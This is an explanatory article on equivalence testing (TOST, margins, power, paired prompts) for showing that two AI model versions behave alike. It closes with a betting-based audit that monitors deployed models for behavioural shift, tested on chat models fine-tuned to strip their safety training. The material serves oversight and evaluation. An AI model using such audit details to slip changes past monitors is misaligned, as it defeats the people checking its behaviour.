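# Equivalence testing for AI model versions: how to show that two versions behave alike, and how small a difference must be to count as none

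## Why a significance test cannot show that two versions are the same

Equivalence testing is a set of statistical methods for showing that two things differ by less than a stated amount. It comes from clinical trials, where a manufacturer may need to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an established one, and psychologists, economists and engineers have since adopted it. Developers of large language models face a similar problem. They replace the model behind a product, often several times a year, and people who rely on the product want to know whether the new model will behave like the old one.

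A *model version* is a fixed set of weights (the numbers a model acquires in training) plus the settings a provider serves them with, such as the standing instructions, the numerical precision and the degree of randomness in choosing words. Changing any of these makes a new version. A version's *character* is the set of stable dispositions it shows across many prompts, such as warmth, candour or readiness to refuse. To study one disposition, a human or automated grader assigns a number, called the *trait score*, to a response or set of responses. In the simplest case, the grader marks each response 1 if it shows the trait and 0 if it does not, and the version's score is the share of 1s.

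That share has to be estimated from a sample, because a version does not always answer a prompt the same way. At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same weights can therefore give a warm reply on one run and a brisk one on the next. Rewording the prompt also shifts the probabilities, and the hardware adds a little noise. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) lists the non-determinism of graphics processors among the ordinary sources of variation in computing experiments.

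### One difference, two verdicts

Suppose an old version shows warmth in 30.0% of its responses and its replacement shows it in 30.5%. The *effect size*, meaning the magnitude of the difference, is half a percentage point. Statisticians often express effect sizes in standard deviations. This one is about 0.011 standard deviations, and by convention 0.2 counts as small.

Whether an analyst will call the difference statistically significant depends on its *standard error*, the typical distance between an estimate and the true value that comes from sampling. With $n$ independent responses from each version, and an overall share $\bar{p}$ of responses that show the trait,

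$$SE = \sqrt{\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})\cdot\frac{2}{n}}, \qquad z = \frac{\text{observed difference}}{SE}.$$

The *p-value* is the probability of getting a z at least this far from zero, in either direction, if the two versions had exactly the same true rate. This assumption is the *null hypothesis*. By convention, analysts reject it and call the result significant when p is below 0.05. The last column of the table gives a 95% confidence interval, a range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data.

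| Responses per version | Standard error | z | p | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.9 points | 0.17 | 0.86 | −5.2 to +6.2 points |
| 100,000 | 0.21 points | 2.43 | 0.015 | +0.1 to +0.9 points |

(30.5% of 500 is 152.5, which is not a possible count, but with 152 or 153 warm responses z would still be about 0.2 or less.) The observed difference is the same in both rows, but the verdicts are opposite. The verdict switches at about 65,000 responses per version, so it depends on the analyst's budget as much as on the models.

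One mistake is to read "not significant" as "the same". With 500 responses per version, the data are compatible with a new version that is five points less warm than the old, or six points warmer. A test's *power* is the probability that it gives a positive result when that result is true. For a significance test, the positive result is "there is a difference". If the true rates had been 30% and 35%, a test with 500 responses per version would have detected the difference only about 39% of the time. Krishnamachari gives the general rule that a large p-value is an absence of evidence against the null hypothesis, not evidence for it. When two versions differ, a developer can make a result of "no significant change" more likely by sampling fewer responses.

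The opposite error is to read "significant" as "meaningfully changed". With 100,000 responses per version, the interval runs from 0.1 to 0.9 points, so the data are evidence against any change as large as one point. This is much better evidence that the two versions behave alike, but a reader who looked only at the p-value would take it as evidence that they do not.

*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026), a review of a decade of statistical reform, illustrates the same problem with the p-value held fixed. In its imaginary trials of a reading app, a gain of 0.30 standard deviations with 100 pupils per group and a gain of 0.03 with 10,000 per group both give p = 0.034. The school district had decided beforehand that a gain below 0.2 would not justify the cost. The large trial shows that the gain is too small, while the small trial leaves open whether it is large enough.

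The formula above also assumes independent observations, and evaluators can easily overstate how many they have. Krishnamachari gives the example of a network simulation that logs a million packets in a single run. The researcher has only one observation, because all the packets share the same random conditions. Similarly, a set of 100,000 language model responses might consist of 1,000 draws on each of 100 prompts. All 100,000 count as observations if the claim concerns only those 100 prompts. But if the claim concerns the prompts that users send in general, the sample size is 100, and the interval in the second row of the table is far too narrow.

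### Are two versions ever exactly equal?

An old argument in statistics and psychology holds that large samples will nearly always turn up trivial differences, because a difference of exactly zero hardly ever occurs. This would make the second error a common problem. The psychologist Jacob Cohen (1994), in *The Earth Is Round (p < .05)*, quotes the statistician John Tukey (1991), in *The Philosophy of Multiple Comparisons*, who thought it foolish to ask whether the effects of A and B differ: "They are always different—for some decimal place". Cohen himself argues that if the true difference is not exactly zero, however small it is, a large enough sample will produce a significant result. He also cites Joseph Berkson, who pointed out in 1938 that if researchers know in advance what a large sample will show, running the test on it is no test at all.

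Paul Meehl (1967), in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics*, explained why differences of exactly zero should be rare. Any measured trait of a person depends on some strong causes and an indefinitely large number of weak ones. For two groups to have exactly the same average, every cause would need the same average in both groups, or the differences would have to cancel exactly. Meehl thought that no psychologist or statistician would give this more than a negligible probability. His example used two seemingly unrelated things, the speed at which schoolchildren name colours and their fathers' religion. They are connected because religion is related to social class, class to vocabulary, and vocabulary to naming colours.

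Meehl also had data from more than 55,000 Minnesota high-school seniors. Among 45 miscellaneous variables, such as birth order, liking for school and interest in woodworking, 91% of the pairings were statistically significant. Cohen reports a separate tabulation in which Meehl and David Lykken paired 15 items for 57,000 students. All 105 pairings were significant, 96% of them at p below 0.000001. These figures support the argument less well than its users sometimes suppose, because many of the relationships, as Cohen notes, were not tiny, so the tables partly record real connections in social life. The figures also concern groups "as they come". Meehl granted that his reasoning is less convincing for true experiments, which assign treatments at random, although he still expected some small effect there.

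Meehl's reasoning applies fairly directly to two versions with different weights. Retraining can change billions of weights at once, and the probability of each response depends on many of them. The two rates of warmth would be exactly equal only if the increases and decreases across all prompts cancelled out, and nothing in training makes them do so. This is an inference from his argument, not a measurement, and it is weaker when the measure is coarse. If the software always picks the most probable word instead of drawing one at random, a small change in the weights often leaves the output unchanged. Two versions may also get equal scores on a list of 200 plainly dangerous requests because both refuse every one.

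Where the argument holds, a table that marks significant changes in traits with asterisks largely reflects how much the developer sampled. Meehl (1978) made much the same criticism of his own field in *Sir Karl, Sir Ronald, and the Slow Progress of Soft Psychology*. He argued that because the null hypothesis is "quasi-always false", summaries of significant differences mostly reflect the power of the tests.

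Replication Index's blog post *The Earth is Flat* (2019) accepts that any exact prediction is probably false, but defends significance testing on the grounds that researchers mostly use it to learn the direction of an effect. A companion post, *Tukey 1991 explains Null-Hypothesis Testing in 8 Paragraphs*, attributes this view to Tukey. On its reading, zero is a boundary between two regions, and rejecting zero shows on which side the truth lies. This is a good defence when the question is about direction, and a developer may well want to know whether a new version has become warmer or cooler. But someone who asks whether two versions behave alike learns from such a result only that the new one is, say, warmer, by an amount that may be too small for anyone to notice. The post also reads Tukey as saying that nobody should ever accept zero, since data cannot establish a precise value.

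### The same model, or the same behaviour?

*In Praise of the Null Hypothesis Statistical Test*, a direct reply to Cohen, disputes his premise that the null hypothesis is always false. Cohen himself allowed an exception. He wrote that the hypothesis of zero difference can be true only in the "bowels of a computer processor" running a simulation, and that even there a stray electron might make it false. Language models, which also run on processors, provide at least one similar case. If a provider serves identical weights under identical settings in March and April, the true difference between the two months is zero, apart from numerical noise, and a larger sample will not reveal a difference.

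Outside users have good reason to ask whether that is so, because they reach most models through an endpoint (a network address that takes prompts and returns responses) and cannot see what runs behind it. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) frames the question as a test of $H_0: \theta_0 = \theta_1$, where $\theta_0$ and $\theta_1$ are the model's parameters at the start and at a later check. The changes it considers include further training, quantisation (storing the weights at lower precision) and a new system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the user's text).

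*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared samples from 31 commercial endpoints, which offered four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, with samples from the weights Meta had released. It found that 11 of the 31 endpoints served a different distribution of responses. The other 20 may well have been faithful, but passing the test does not prove it, because the test can miss real differences. Its median power against a range of known distortions was 77.4%.

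*DiFR* (2025) distinguishes checks that compare outputs with a reference distribution, as Gao and colleagues do, from checks that fix a shared random seed. With the seed fixed, the same weights should produce nearly the same random draws, so a checker can compare individual outputs rather than relying on frequencies alone.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) provides a longer record. It queried 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and identified 37 suspected changes on 29 of them, leaving 160 with no flagged change. That would be hard to explain if any two samples had to differ, although the study had no record of true changes to check its flags against. Even though the study was testing for exact identity, it needed a tolerance, so it flagged a shift only if it was large both in absolute terms and relative to the endpoint's own past variation.

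Cohen conceded that a test of whether an effect is exactly zero may be valid where any departure from chance is meaningful, as in laboratory experiments on clairvoyance. The same applies to checking an endpoint for a silent substitution, because any real difference means that the provider has changed something. In a planned upgrade, however, the developer already knows that the weights have changed, so a test of identity is open to Berkson's objection that everyone knows the answer before the data arrive. Nobody yet knows how much the behaviour has changed.

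A quantised copy is a different version, but it may behave so much like the original that no user could tell them apart. Monitoring for behavioural change falls between testing whether two versions are the same and testing whether they behave alike. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) sends a fixed set of ordinary prompts to an endpoint over time and accumulates evidence that the answers have shifted, without trying to establish whose model it is. An alarm from such a system is good evidence of a shift, but a smaller p-value does not show whether the shift is large enough to matter to anyone.

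### The equivalence margin

To answer it, someone has to say how large a difference still counts as none. That number is the *equivalence margin*, usually written $\Delta$: the largest difference, fixed in advance, that still counts as no meaningful difference. Some sources call it an equivalence bound or a tolerance. If $\delta$ is the true difference between the versions, the claim of sameness becomes

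$$-\Delta < \delta < \Delta,$$

which data can support, for instance through the standard procedure of two one-sided tests (TOST). Patra and Jha stress that this is a different claim from exact equality. An equivalence test does not show that an effect is zero, and evidence that favours exactly zero over some alternative does not by itself show that the effect is negligible.

Researchers who evaluate language models have begun to state margins, though often for comparisons other than old version against new. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compares eight different models in pairs and treats two models as equivalent if their average difference on its fidelity measure is under five percentage points. It also reports results for margins of three and seven points. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of logic puzzles in English and Korean, tests whether each model's overall success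 rate is the same in both languages, allowing a difference of ten points either way. On 900 matched pairs of puzzles per model, an ordinary significance test found a difference between the languages for four of the 12 models, but none of the four gaps exceeded 4.8 points. *NOLLI* needed its ten-point margin to describe these cases as "statistically distinguishable, practically equivalent".

Suppose the developer in the invented example had set a margin of two percentage points. The interval from 500 responses, −5.2 to +6.2, extends well past the margin on both sides, so the developer can claim neither a difference nor equivalence. The interval from 100,000 responses, 0.1 to 0.9, lies wholly inside the margin, so the developer can say that the two versions are equally warm to within two points, even though the difference is statistically significant (p = 0.015). With a margin of half a point,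 neither sample would support that claim. The 200,000 responses can't settle which margin to use, because that depends on how a difference in warmth affects the people who talk to the model. Until the developer chooses a margin, the claim that the new version is as warm as the old doesn't specify how large a difference it allows.

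## The two one-sided tests, step by step

To support a claim of sameness, the analyst turns the ordinary null hypothesis round and assumes at the start that the versions differ by at least the equivalence margin $\Delta$. With $\delta$ again standing for the true difference, new version minus old, the hypotheses are

$$H_0: \delta \le -\Delta \ \text{ or } \ \delta \ge \Delta, \qquad H_1: -\Delta < \delta < \Delta.$$

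If the data are too sparse to reject $H_0$, the developer cannot claim equivalence, so sampling fewer responses no longer helps them make that claim.

The standard procedure comes from drug regulation. Schuirmann (1987), in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, described it for studies that check whether two products, such as a generic drug and the original, deliver the same average amount of the drug to the blood. Schuirmann, who worked at the US Food and Drug Administration, insisted that medical and pharmaceutical experts, not statisticians, should choose the margin. His procedure splits $H_0$ into its two halves and tests each separately.

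### Two tests and one p-value

In the example of warmth, the *lower test* deals with the possibility that the new version is less warm than the old by $\Delta$ or more. The *upper test* deals with the possibility that it is warmer by $\Delta$ or more. If $d$ is the observed difference and $SE$ its standard error, the test statistics are

$$z_{\text{lower}} = \frac{d + \Delta}{SE}, \qquad z_{\text{upper}} = \frac{\Delta - d}{SE}.$$

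Each statistic is the number of standard errors between the observed difference and one edge of the margin. A test rejects its half of $H_0$ when its statistic reaches 1.645, a value that a standard normal variable exceeds 5% of the time. For small samples, Schuirmann used Student's t distribution, which raises the threshold to 1.81 in a study with 12 subjects. The developer may claim equivalence only if both tests reject.

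For the two invented versions, warm in 30.0% and 30.5% of their responses, and a margin of two percentage points, the tests give these results:

| Responses per version | SE | Lower test | Upper test | Overall p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.9 points | z = 0.86, p = 0.19 | z = 0.52, p = 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 100,000 | 0.21 points | z = 12.2, p < 0.001 | z = 7.3, p < 0.001 | < 0.001 |

The overall p-value is the larger of the two, and SAS, a widely used statistics package, reports it that way. An example in *Equivalence Tests*, from the manual of another package, marginaleffects, shows why. A model predicts that a typical car will travel 19.7 miles on a gallon of fuel, with a standard error of 1, and the analyst wants to know whether the true figure lies between 17 and 18. The data clearly rule out a figure below 17 (p = 0.004) but not one above 18 (p = 0.951). An analyst who used the smaller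 p-value would conclude that the true figure lies between 17 and 18, even though the estimate is above that range.

### Why each test may use the full 5%

The developer can claim equivalence only if both tests reject at the 5% level, so adding the second test can only lower the risk of a false claim.

Suppose the new version is really two points warmer, exactly at the edge of the margin. The lower test will probably reject, correctly, because the true difference is far above −2. A false claim of equivalence then depends on the upper test, which has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting. If the new version is really two points cooler, a false claim depends on the lower test, which also has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting. The true difference cannot be at both edges at once, so the chance of a false claim never exceeds 5%.

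*Bioequivalence trials, intersection-union tests and equivalence confidence sets* (Berger and Hsu, 1996) classes TOST as an *intersection-union test*. In such a test, the analyst makes the claim only if every component test rejects, and each component may use the full error rate. Berger's guest post in *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn’s “Blood Simple” with a response by Senn* (Berger and Senn, 2014) contrasts this with the *union-intersection test*, where one rejection is enough for the claim. The chances of error then accumulate, so each component has to use a smaller rate.

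The ordinary two-sided significance test works this second way. An analyst reports a difference if the result is far enough from zero in either direction, so the allowed error rate in each direction is only 2.5%, and the critical value is 1.96 instead of 1.645.

### The 90% interval must lie inside the margin

A confidence interval gives the same result. The lower test rejects when $(d+\Delta)/SE \ge 1.645$, which rearranges to $d - 1.645\,SE \ge -\Delta$. The upper test rejects when $d + 1.645\,SE \le \Delta$. The left-hand sides of the last two inequalities are the ends of the ordinary 90% confidence interval, so both tests reject exactly when the whole interval lies between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$.

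With 100,000 responses per version, the 90% interval runs from 0.16 to 0.84 points, well inside a margin of two points. With 500, it runs from −4.3 to +5.3 and extends past the margin on both sides. It is usually better to publish the interval, because readers who would have chosen another margin can apply their own. With the larger sample, a reader whose margin is one point would also conclude that the versions are equivalent.

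A 5% test goes with a 90% interval rather than a 95% one because the interval leaves out 5% at each end, one end for each of the two tests. An analyst who requires the 95% interval to lie inside the margin is running each test at 2.5%, which is stricter and needs more data.

Berger and Hsu warn against concluding from this match that any 90% interval gives a 5% test. The match holds only when the interval leaves the same probability at each end, as *On the Confidence Intervals in Bioequivalence Studies* (2023) also points out. A 90% interval that leaves 2% at one end and 8% at the other carries up to an 8% risk of a false claim at one edge of the margin. Intervals for a rare behaviour are often lopsided, and software that looks for the shortest interval can produce unequal tails. The safe course is to compute each end separately as a 95% one-sided limit.

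### Four possible outcomes

Significance and equivalence are separate questions, so a comparison can end in four ways. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) has language-model examples of three of them. It compares models built from many small sub-networks, where a router sends each word fragment to a few sub-networks. The score is the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next word fragment, and the main margin is 0.03.

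Two training runs of one design, differing only in random seed, ended 0.013 apart (95% interval 0.005 to 0.021). This difference is significant but lies inside the margin. Two runs of a second design ended 0.003 apart, with an interval that included zero and also lay inside the margin. A model with another kind of router had a loss 0.033 lower than the best of the main group (90% interval 0.025 to 0.041). That gap is significant, and the test does not show equivalence.

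The best evidence on how often each outcome occurs comes from compressed models, which are copies of an original made cheaper to run, usually by quantisation. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 comparisons from public records, each between a compressed model and its original on one task. He applied both an ordinary significance test and a TOST with a margin of two percentage points. The counts in the last column follow from his totals by subtraction.

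| Significant difference? | Equivalence shown? | What the developer may say | Example | Singh's comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | The data do not settle the matter | Warmth, 500 responses per version | 1,207 (71%) |
| Yes | No | The versions differ, perhaps by more than the margin | Model with another router | 379 (22%) |
| No | Yes | Any difference is smaller than the margin | Two runs of the second design | 110 (6%) |
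| Yes | Yes | The versions differ, by less than the margin | Warmth, 100,000 responses per version | 11 (under 1%) |

Most of the public record therefore cannot settle the question either way, partly because many of the comparisons covered a single school subject with 100 or 200 questions. The collection also contains only what volunteers and one vendor chose to publish, so it is not a random sample of compressed models.

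The combination of "different" and "equivalent" is rare mainly because it requires a large sample. The observed difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant, and at least 1.645 standard errors inside the margin to be equivalent. Both can hold only if the margin is at least 3.6 standard errors wide on each side. In the warmth example, this takes about 13,700 responses per version, so a smaller study cannot produce both verdicts. Hait (2026), in *When Is a Relevance Threshold Statistically Resolvable?*, describes how the range of detectable but negligible differences grows with the sample until it takes up nearly the whole margin.

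Readers also tend to read too much into "different, and not shown equivalent". The model with another router differs from the main group, but its interval of 0.025 to 0.041 includes values on both sides of the 0.03 margin. Hait notes that the entire interval has to lie outside the margin to establish that a difference exceeds it. Similarly, Schuirmann notes that a failed equivalence test does not show that the products differ, and that a further study of the same products might still establish that they are equivalent.

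### The older method that TOST replaced

Before TOST, drug companies usually ran an ordinary significance test and checked its power. They declared the products equivalent if the test found no significant difference and would have had an estimated 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the margin. A developer may be tempted to argue in the same way that the evaluation was large enough to have caught any important change.

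Schuirmann showed that this "power approach" can give the absurd result that more precise data turn a pass into a failure. In his example, the margin is 20 units and the observed difference is 10. With a standard error of 6, the difference is not significant and the power is adequate, so the company may declare equivalence. With a standard error of 2, the same difference is significant, so the company may not. Under TOST, the imprecise study fails and the precise one passes. The observed difference is 10 units inside the margin, which is 1.7 standard errors in the imprecise study, short of the required 1.81, and 5 standard errors in the precise one.

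The power approach also has no fixed error rate. Schuirmann calculated that its chance of falsely claiming equivalence could reach 6.0% in a study with 12 subjects and 9.6% in a larger one, and that the maximum approaches 20% as studies grow. In very precise studies the chance falls almost to zero, but nearly all products that really are equivalent also fail the test. The two versions in the example would fail it with 100,000 responses each, because p = 0.015.

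### How likely is a positive verdict?

A developer can work out the power of an equivalence test before collecting any data. By the interval rule, the verdict is "equivalent" when $d$ falls between $-\Delta + 1.645\,SE$ and $\Delta - 1.645\,SE$. In a large sample, $d$ has an approximately normal distribution centred on the true difference $\delta$, with standard deviation $SE$. The power is therefore

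$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta-\delta}{SE} - 1.645\right) - \Phi\!\left(1.645 - \frac{\Delta+\delta}{SE}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. Hait gives the same expression in a slightly more general form. If the two versions have exactly the same true rate, so that $\delta = 0$, it simplifies to

$$\text{power} = 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{SE} - 1.645\right) - 1.$$

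For 80% power, $\Phi$ must equal 0.9, so its argument must be 1.28. The margin must then be 1.645 + 1.28 = 2.93 standard errors. With a margin of two points, the standard error must be 0.68 points, which requires about 9,000 responses per version at a rate of 30%. With 5,000 responses per version, the power is only about 41%.

The formula also implies a minimum sample size. If the margin is less than 1.645 standard errors, the interval is wider than the range between the negative and positive margins, and no result can show equivalence. For a two-point margin, the standard error must be below 1.22 points, which takes about 2,850 responses per version. The experiment with 500 responses per version could not have shown equivalence. Even if both versions had been warm in exactly 30% of their responses, the interval would have run from −4.8 to +4.8 points.

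A better test could help somewhat, since Berger and Hsu derived one more powerful than the test in the American and European guidelines of the time. But Hait proves a limit that applies to every procedure, and it shows that 500 responses per version don't hold enough information. Suppose the analyst only has to tell a difference below one point from a difference above three points, which is much easier than deciding at two. With 500 responses per version, the sum of the two worst-case error rates is still at least about 0.73. An analyst who ignored the data and always gave the same answer would have a sum of 1. With 100,000 responses per version, Hait's bound falls to about one in a million.

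### Sending both versions the same prompts

These sample sizes assume that the two versions' responses are unrelated. In practice a developer can send both versions the same prompts and analyse the difference prompt by prompt. Schuirmann's drug studies used the same idea, in that every subject took both products and served as his or her own comparison. If the scores of both versions have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and a correlation of $\rho$ across prompts, the standard deviation of the paired difference is

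$$\sigma_{\text{paired}} = \sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)},$$

compared with $\sigma\sqrt{2}$ for unrelated samples. Pairing removes the variation that comes from some prompts being easier, or more inviting of warmth, than others.

*The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses paired TOST as its main analysis, comparing the scores each text segment received under two conditions. The scores have a standard deviation of 13 to 15 on a 100-point scale, and the margin is three points. At a standard deviation of 14, an unpaired test would need about 370 segments per condition for 80% power. If the paired scores had a correlation of 0.8 (chosen here for illustration), pairing would reduce this to about 75. The paper also reports unpaired tests, which support the same conclusions.

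For items that a model either passes or fails, the calculation takes a particularly simple form. Score each item +1 if only the new version passes, −1 if only the old version passes, and 0 if they agree. The average of these scores is the net difference $\delta$. Their squares are 1 wherever the versions disagree and 0 elsewhere, so the average square is the disagreement rate $q$, and the variance is $q - \delta^2$. As $\delta$ is small, the standard deviation is about $\sqrt{q}$. The number of items needed for 80% power, when the true net difference is zero, is

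$$n \approx q\left(\frac{2.93}{\Delta}\right)^2.$$

In Singh's collection the median disagreement rate was 12%. At that rate, a test with a margin of two points needs about 2,570 items. Singh's tables give 1,855, which is too low and yields a power of only about 60%. His formula assigns the whole 20% risk of missing a true equivalence to one edge of the margin, but the observed difference can fall outside either edge. The error changes the sample sizes for paired and unrelated samples by the same factor, so his finding that unrelated samples need 4.2 times as many items still holds. His observation that a benchmark's difficulty does not determine the sample size also holds. GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, needs only about a third as many items as the broader and easier MMLU, because compressed models disagree with their originals less often on GPQA.

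A true difference of exactly zero is the most favourable case, and for versions with different weights it is also an unlikely one. The requirement rises steeply as the true difference approaches the margin:

| True net difference | Items needed (12% disagreement, two-point margin, 80% power) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2,570 |
| 0.5 points | 3,350 |
| 1 point | 7,400 |
| 1.5 points | 29,600 |
| 2 points | No sample is large enough |

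In the last row the versions differ by exactly the margin, so the chance of a positive verdict stays at 5% however many items the developer adds. The number of items needed is inversely proportional to the square of the margin, so a one-point margin needs four times as many items as a two-point margin.

Pairing helps much less when responses vary at random. Suppose every prompt has a 30% chance of a warm reply from either version. If each version replies once to each prompt, the two replies will disagree 42% of the time even if the versions are identical, and the standard error will be the same as for unrelated samples. Pairing starts to help when some prompts are more likely than others to get a warm reply. If half of them get one 5% of the time and the other half 55%, the overall rate is still 30%, but the disagreement rate falls to about 30% and the number of prompts needed drops from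 9,000 to about 6,300.

Pairing also requires records that link the two results for each item. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) tested 5,000 problem instances under two conditions and kept the individual outcomes, but did not link them across the conditions. It instead based its claim of equivalence, with a 5% margin, on the averages of three runs. The paper acknowledges that a paired test on the 5,000 instances would have been stronger and required no more model calls.

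### Many responses to few prompts

According to the paper, the three runs in that study varied because of randomness on the server, not because each run drew a new sample of problems. Their close agreement shows that the averages are repeatable on the same problems, but it is not evidence about other problems of the same kind.

A developer who tests a version's character can easily make the same mistake. Sampling a model again costs very little, while writing good prompts takes work, so the natural design is a short list of prompts with a great many responses to each. Suppose the 100,000 responses per version in the running example came from 50 prompts, with 2,000 responses to each. The change in warmth will not be the same on every prompt. A new version might be ten points warmer when users describe a bereavement and five points cooler when they ask about tax. Let $\tau$ be the standard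 deviation of these true per-prompt differences, $k$ the number of prompts, $r$ the number of responses per prompt from each version, and $\sigma_w^2$ the random variance of the difference between two single replies to one prompt. If the 50 prompts are a random sample from those that users send, then

$$SE^2 = \frac{\tau^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{k\,r}.$$

With $\tau$ equal to ten points, the first term contributes $10/\sqrt{50} = 1.41$ points. The second contributes about 0.21, the standard error from the earlier calculation. Together they give a standard error of 1.43 points, and the 90% interval runs from about −1.9 to +2.9. The margin of two points is 1.4 standard errors, below the floor of 1.645, so the developer cannot certify equivalence for prompts in general. Doubling the responses to 4,000 per prompt would reduce the standard error only from 1.43 to 1.42. Even unlimited responses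 would leave it at 1.41, above the maximum of 1.22 that the test allows.

The verdict changes if the claim covers only those 50 prompts. The per-prompt differences are then fixed facts rather than a source of sampling error, so the first term disappears. The interval is again 0.16 to 0.84, and the developer can say that average warmth on this list is the same to within two points. That may be enough if, for instance, a company sends the model the same 50 standard prompts every day. Patra and Jha make the general point that sampling mainly determines the population to which a result applies, and a user can still apply a valid calculation to the wrong population.

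The remedy is to spread the responses over more prompts. With $\tau$ still at ten points, a two-point margin and no true average difference, 80% power needs roughly the following:

| Responses per prompt | Prompts needed | Total responses per version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,200 | 9,200 |
| 10 | 1,110 | 11,100 |
| 100 | 300 | 30,000 |
| 2,000 | 220 | 440,000 |

Ten responses to each of about 1,100 prompts work as well as 2,000 responses to each of 220, with a fortieth as many responses in total. The best balance depends on how much work each prompt takes to write and on $\tau$, which the developer has to estimate from a pilot study. Every row has more than 200 prompts because collecting more responses per prompt can't make up for having too few prompts.

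For each prompt, the analyst averages each version's responses and subtracts one average from the other. The analyst then runs an ordinary paired TOST on these differences, whose spread already includes both sources of variation. *Response drift across frontier large language models* similarly reduces each model's results to 62 values, one per question, and runs TOST on those. However, its test treats the two sets of values as unrelated, so it gains nothing from pairing.

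A developer may need to sample more than prompts. In a separate experiment, Singh compressed four models with two methods and repeated each compression five times, using a different random selection of calibration text (sample text the method uses to adjust the weights) each time. On the 14,042 questions of MMLU, the standard error from the questions was about 0.4 points. The standard deviation between repetitions was larger for every model and method, and reached 2.5 points in one case. A test on 14,042 questions can certify one compressed copy, but certifying the compression method would take many more copies, just as certifying warmth in general takes many more prompts.

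The formula also assumes random sampling, and nothing in the calculation tests that assumption. If the developer's staff wrote the 1,110 prompts, the standard error describes how much the result would vary across other prompts the same staff might have written. Real users may ask about other things, and more prompts from the same staff would not show how the versions compare on those.

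## Tests that presume sameness and tests that must prove it

An analyst who runs TOST presumes a meaningful difference until the data rule it out. Some tests for language models also have a tolerance but use it the other way round. In such a *tolerance audit*, the analyst assumes that any difference is within the tolerance and raises an alarm only if the data show otherwise. For a difference in averages, the two null hypotheses are

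$$\text{TOST: } H_0: |\delta| \ge \Delta, \qquad \text{tolerance audit: } H_0: |\delta| \le \Delta.$$

A 5% error rate in TOST limits the chance of calling two versions equivalent when they are not, whereas in a tolerance audit it limits the chance of an alarm when the versions are close enough.

In the warmth example, with a margin of two points and 5,000 responses per version, the simplest tolerance audit raises an alarm when the observed difference exceeds 3.5 points, which is 1.645 standard errors beyond the margin.

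| True difference in warmth | TOST | Tolerance audit |
|---|---|---|
| None | No verdict of equivalence in 59% of runs | False alarm in under 0.1% of runs |
| Three points | False verdict of equivalence in 0.3% of runs | No alarm in 71% of runs |

In the second row, the versions differ by more than the margin, but the audit usually detects no difference. A developer who reported that result as "no meaningful change" would be making a claim the audit cannot support.

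### An audit by betting

*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a tolerance audit designed for companies that keep training a model after it has passed its safety evaluation. It is also designed for regulators who have certified a model and can now only send prompts to the deployed version and read the replies.

The auditor needs a *behaviour score*, a number from 0 to 1 for each reply. In the main experiments this was a toxicity score from Perspective API, an automated service whose score estimates the share of readers who would find a text toxic. Over many prompts, each version produces a distribution of scores. The null hypothesis is that the distance between the two distributions is at most a tolerance ε:

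$$H_0: D(P_{\text{old}}, P_{\text{new}}) \le \varepsilon.$$

Richter and colleagues define the distance, $D$, using a small neural network, $\phi$, that takes a score and returns a bounded number. $D$ is the largest average gap between $\phi(\text{old score})$ and $\phi(\text{new score})$ that any network of this kind can produce. Unlike a difference in averages, $D$ can detect a change in the shape of the distribution, such as a few more extremely toxic replies.

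The auditor starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and proceeds as follows:

1. Send the same prompt to both versions and score the replies, giving $b$ for the old version and $b'$ for the new.
2. Compute the betting score, using a network trained only on earlier prompts:

$$S = \frac{1 + \phi(b) - \phi(b')}{\exp(\varepsilon)}.$$

3. Multiply the wealth by $S$.
4. If the wealth has reached $1/\alpha$, which is 20 for a 5% error rate, stop and declare that the behaviour has changed by more than ε.
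5. Otherwise, retrain the network on all the scores so far and go on to the next prompt. (In practice the auditor works in batches and multiplies the scores within each batch.)

If the two versions score differently, the network learns which scores are more typical of the old one, the numerator exceeds 1 on average, and the wealth tends to grow. Dividing by $\exp(\varepsilon)$ reduces the wealth slightly at every bet. If the numerator were always 1.02, the wealth would reach 20 after 152 prompts with ε = 0 and after 306 with ε = 0.01. With ε = 0.02, the reduction would slightly exceed the gain, and the wealth would never reach 20.

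Dividing by $\exp(\varepsilon)$ also makes the error rate valid. If the null hypothesis is true, the numerator averages at most $1 + \varepsilon$, which is never more than $\exp(\varepsilon)$. The average betting score is therefore at most 1, so the auditor cannot expect to profit from the bet.

The auditor may check after every batch because a player who starts with 1 in a fair or unfavorable game has an expected wealth of at most 1 under any stopping rule. If 6% of players reached 20 and stopped there, their wealth alone would bring the average to 1.2, which is impossible. So the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%, a result known as Ville's inequality.

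Ordinary tests have no such protection. Someone who keeps checking an ordinary p-value as the data come in is certain to get a significant result eventually, even if there is no difference (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026, *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*). Richter and colleagues compared their audit with a standard Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, repeated after every batch, on pairs of samples from the same model. For two of the three models tested, the repeated test gave false alarms in 8.3% of runs, while the audit never exceeded 4.2%. With 24 runs per model, that is two false alarms against one or none, so the proof is stronger support for the audit than this experiment is.

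### What the audit detected

Richter and colleagues first set ε to zero, so that any change should trigger an alarm. They trained three small chat models further on unsafe replies to remove their safety training, and saved ten corrupted copies of each. In almost 80% of runs with up to 2,000 prompts, the audit flagged even the corrupted copies of Llama 3 8B that were closest to the original.

They then allowed some change. To choose ε, they measured how far the scores moved under some change that served as a yardstick.

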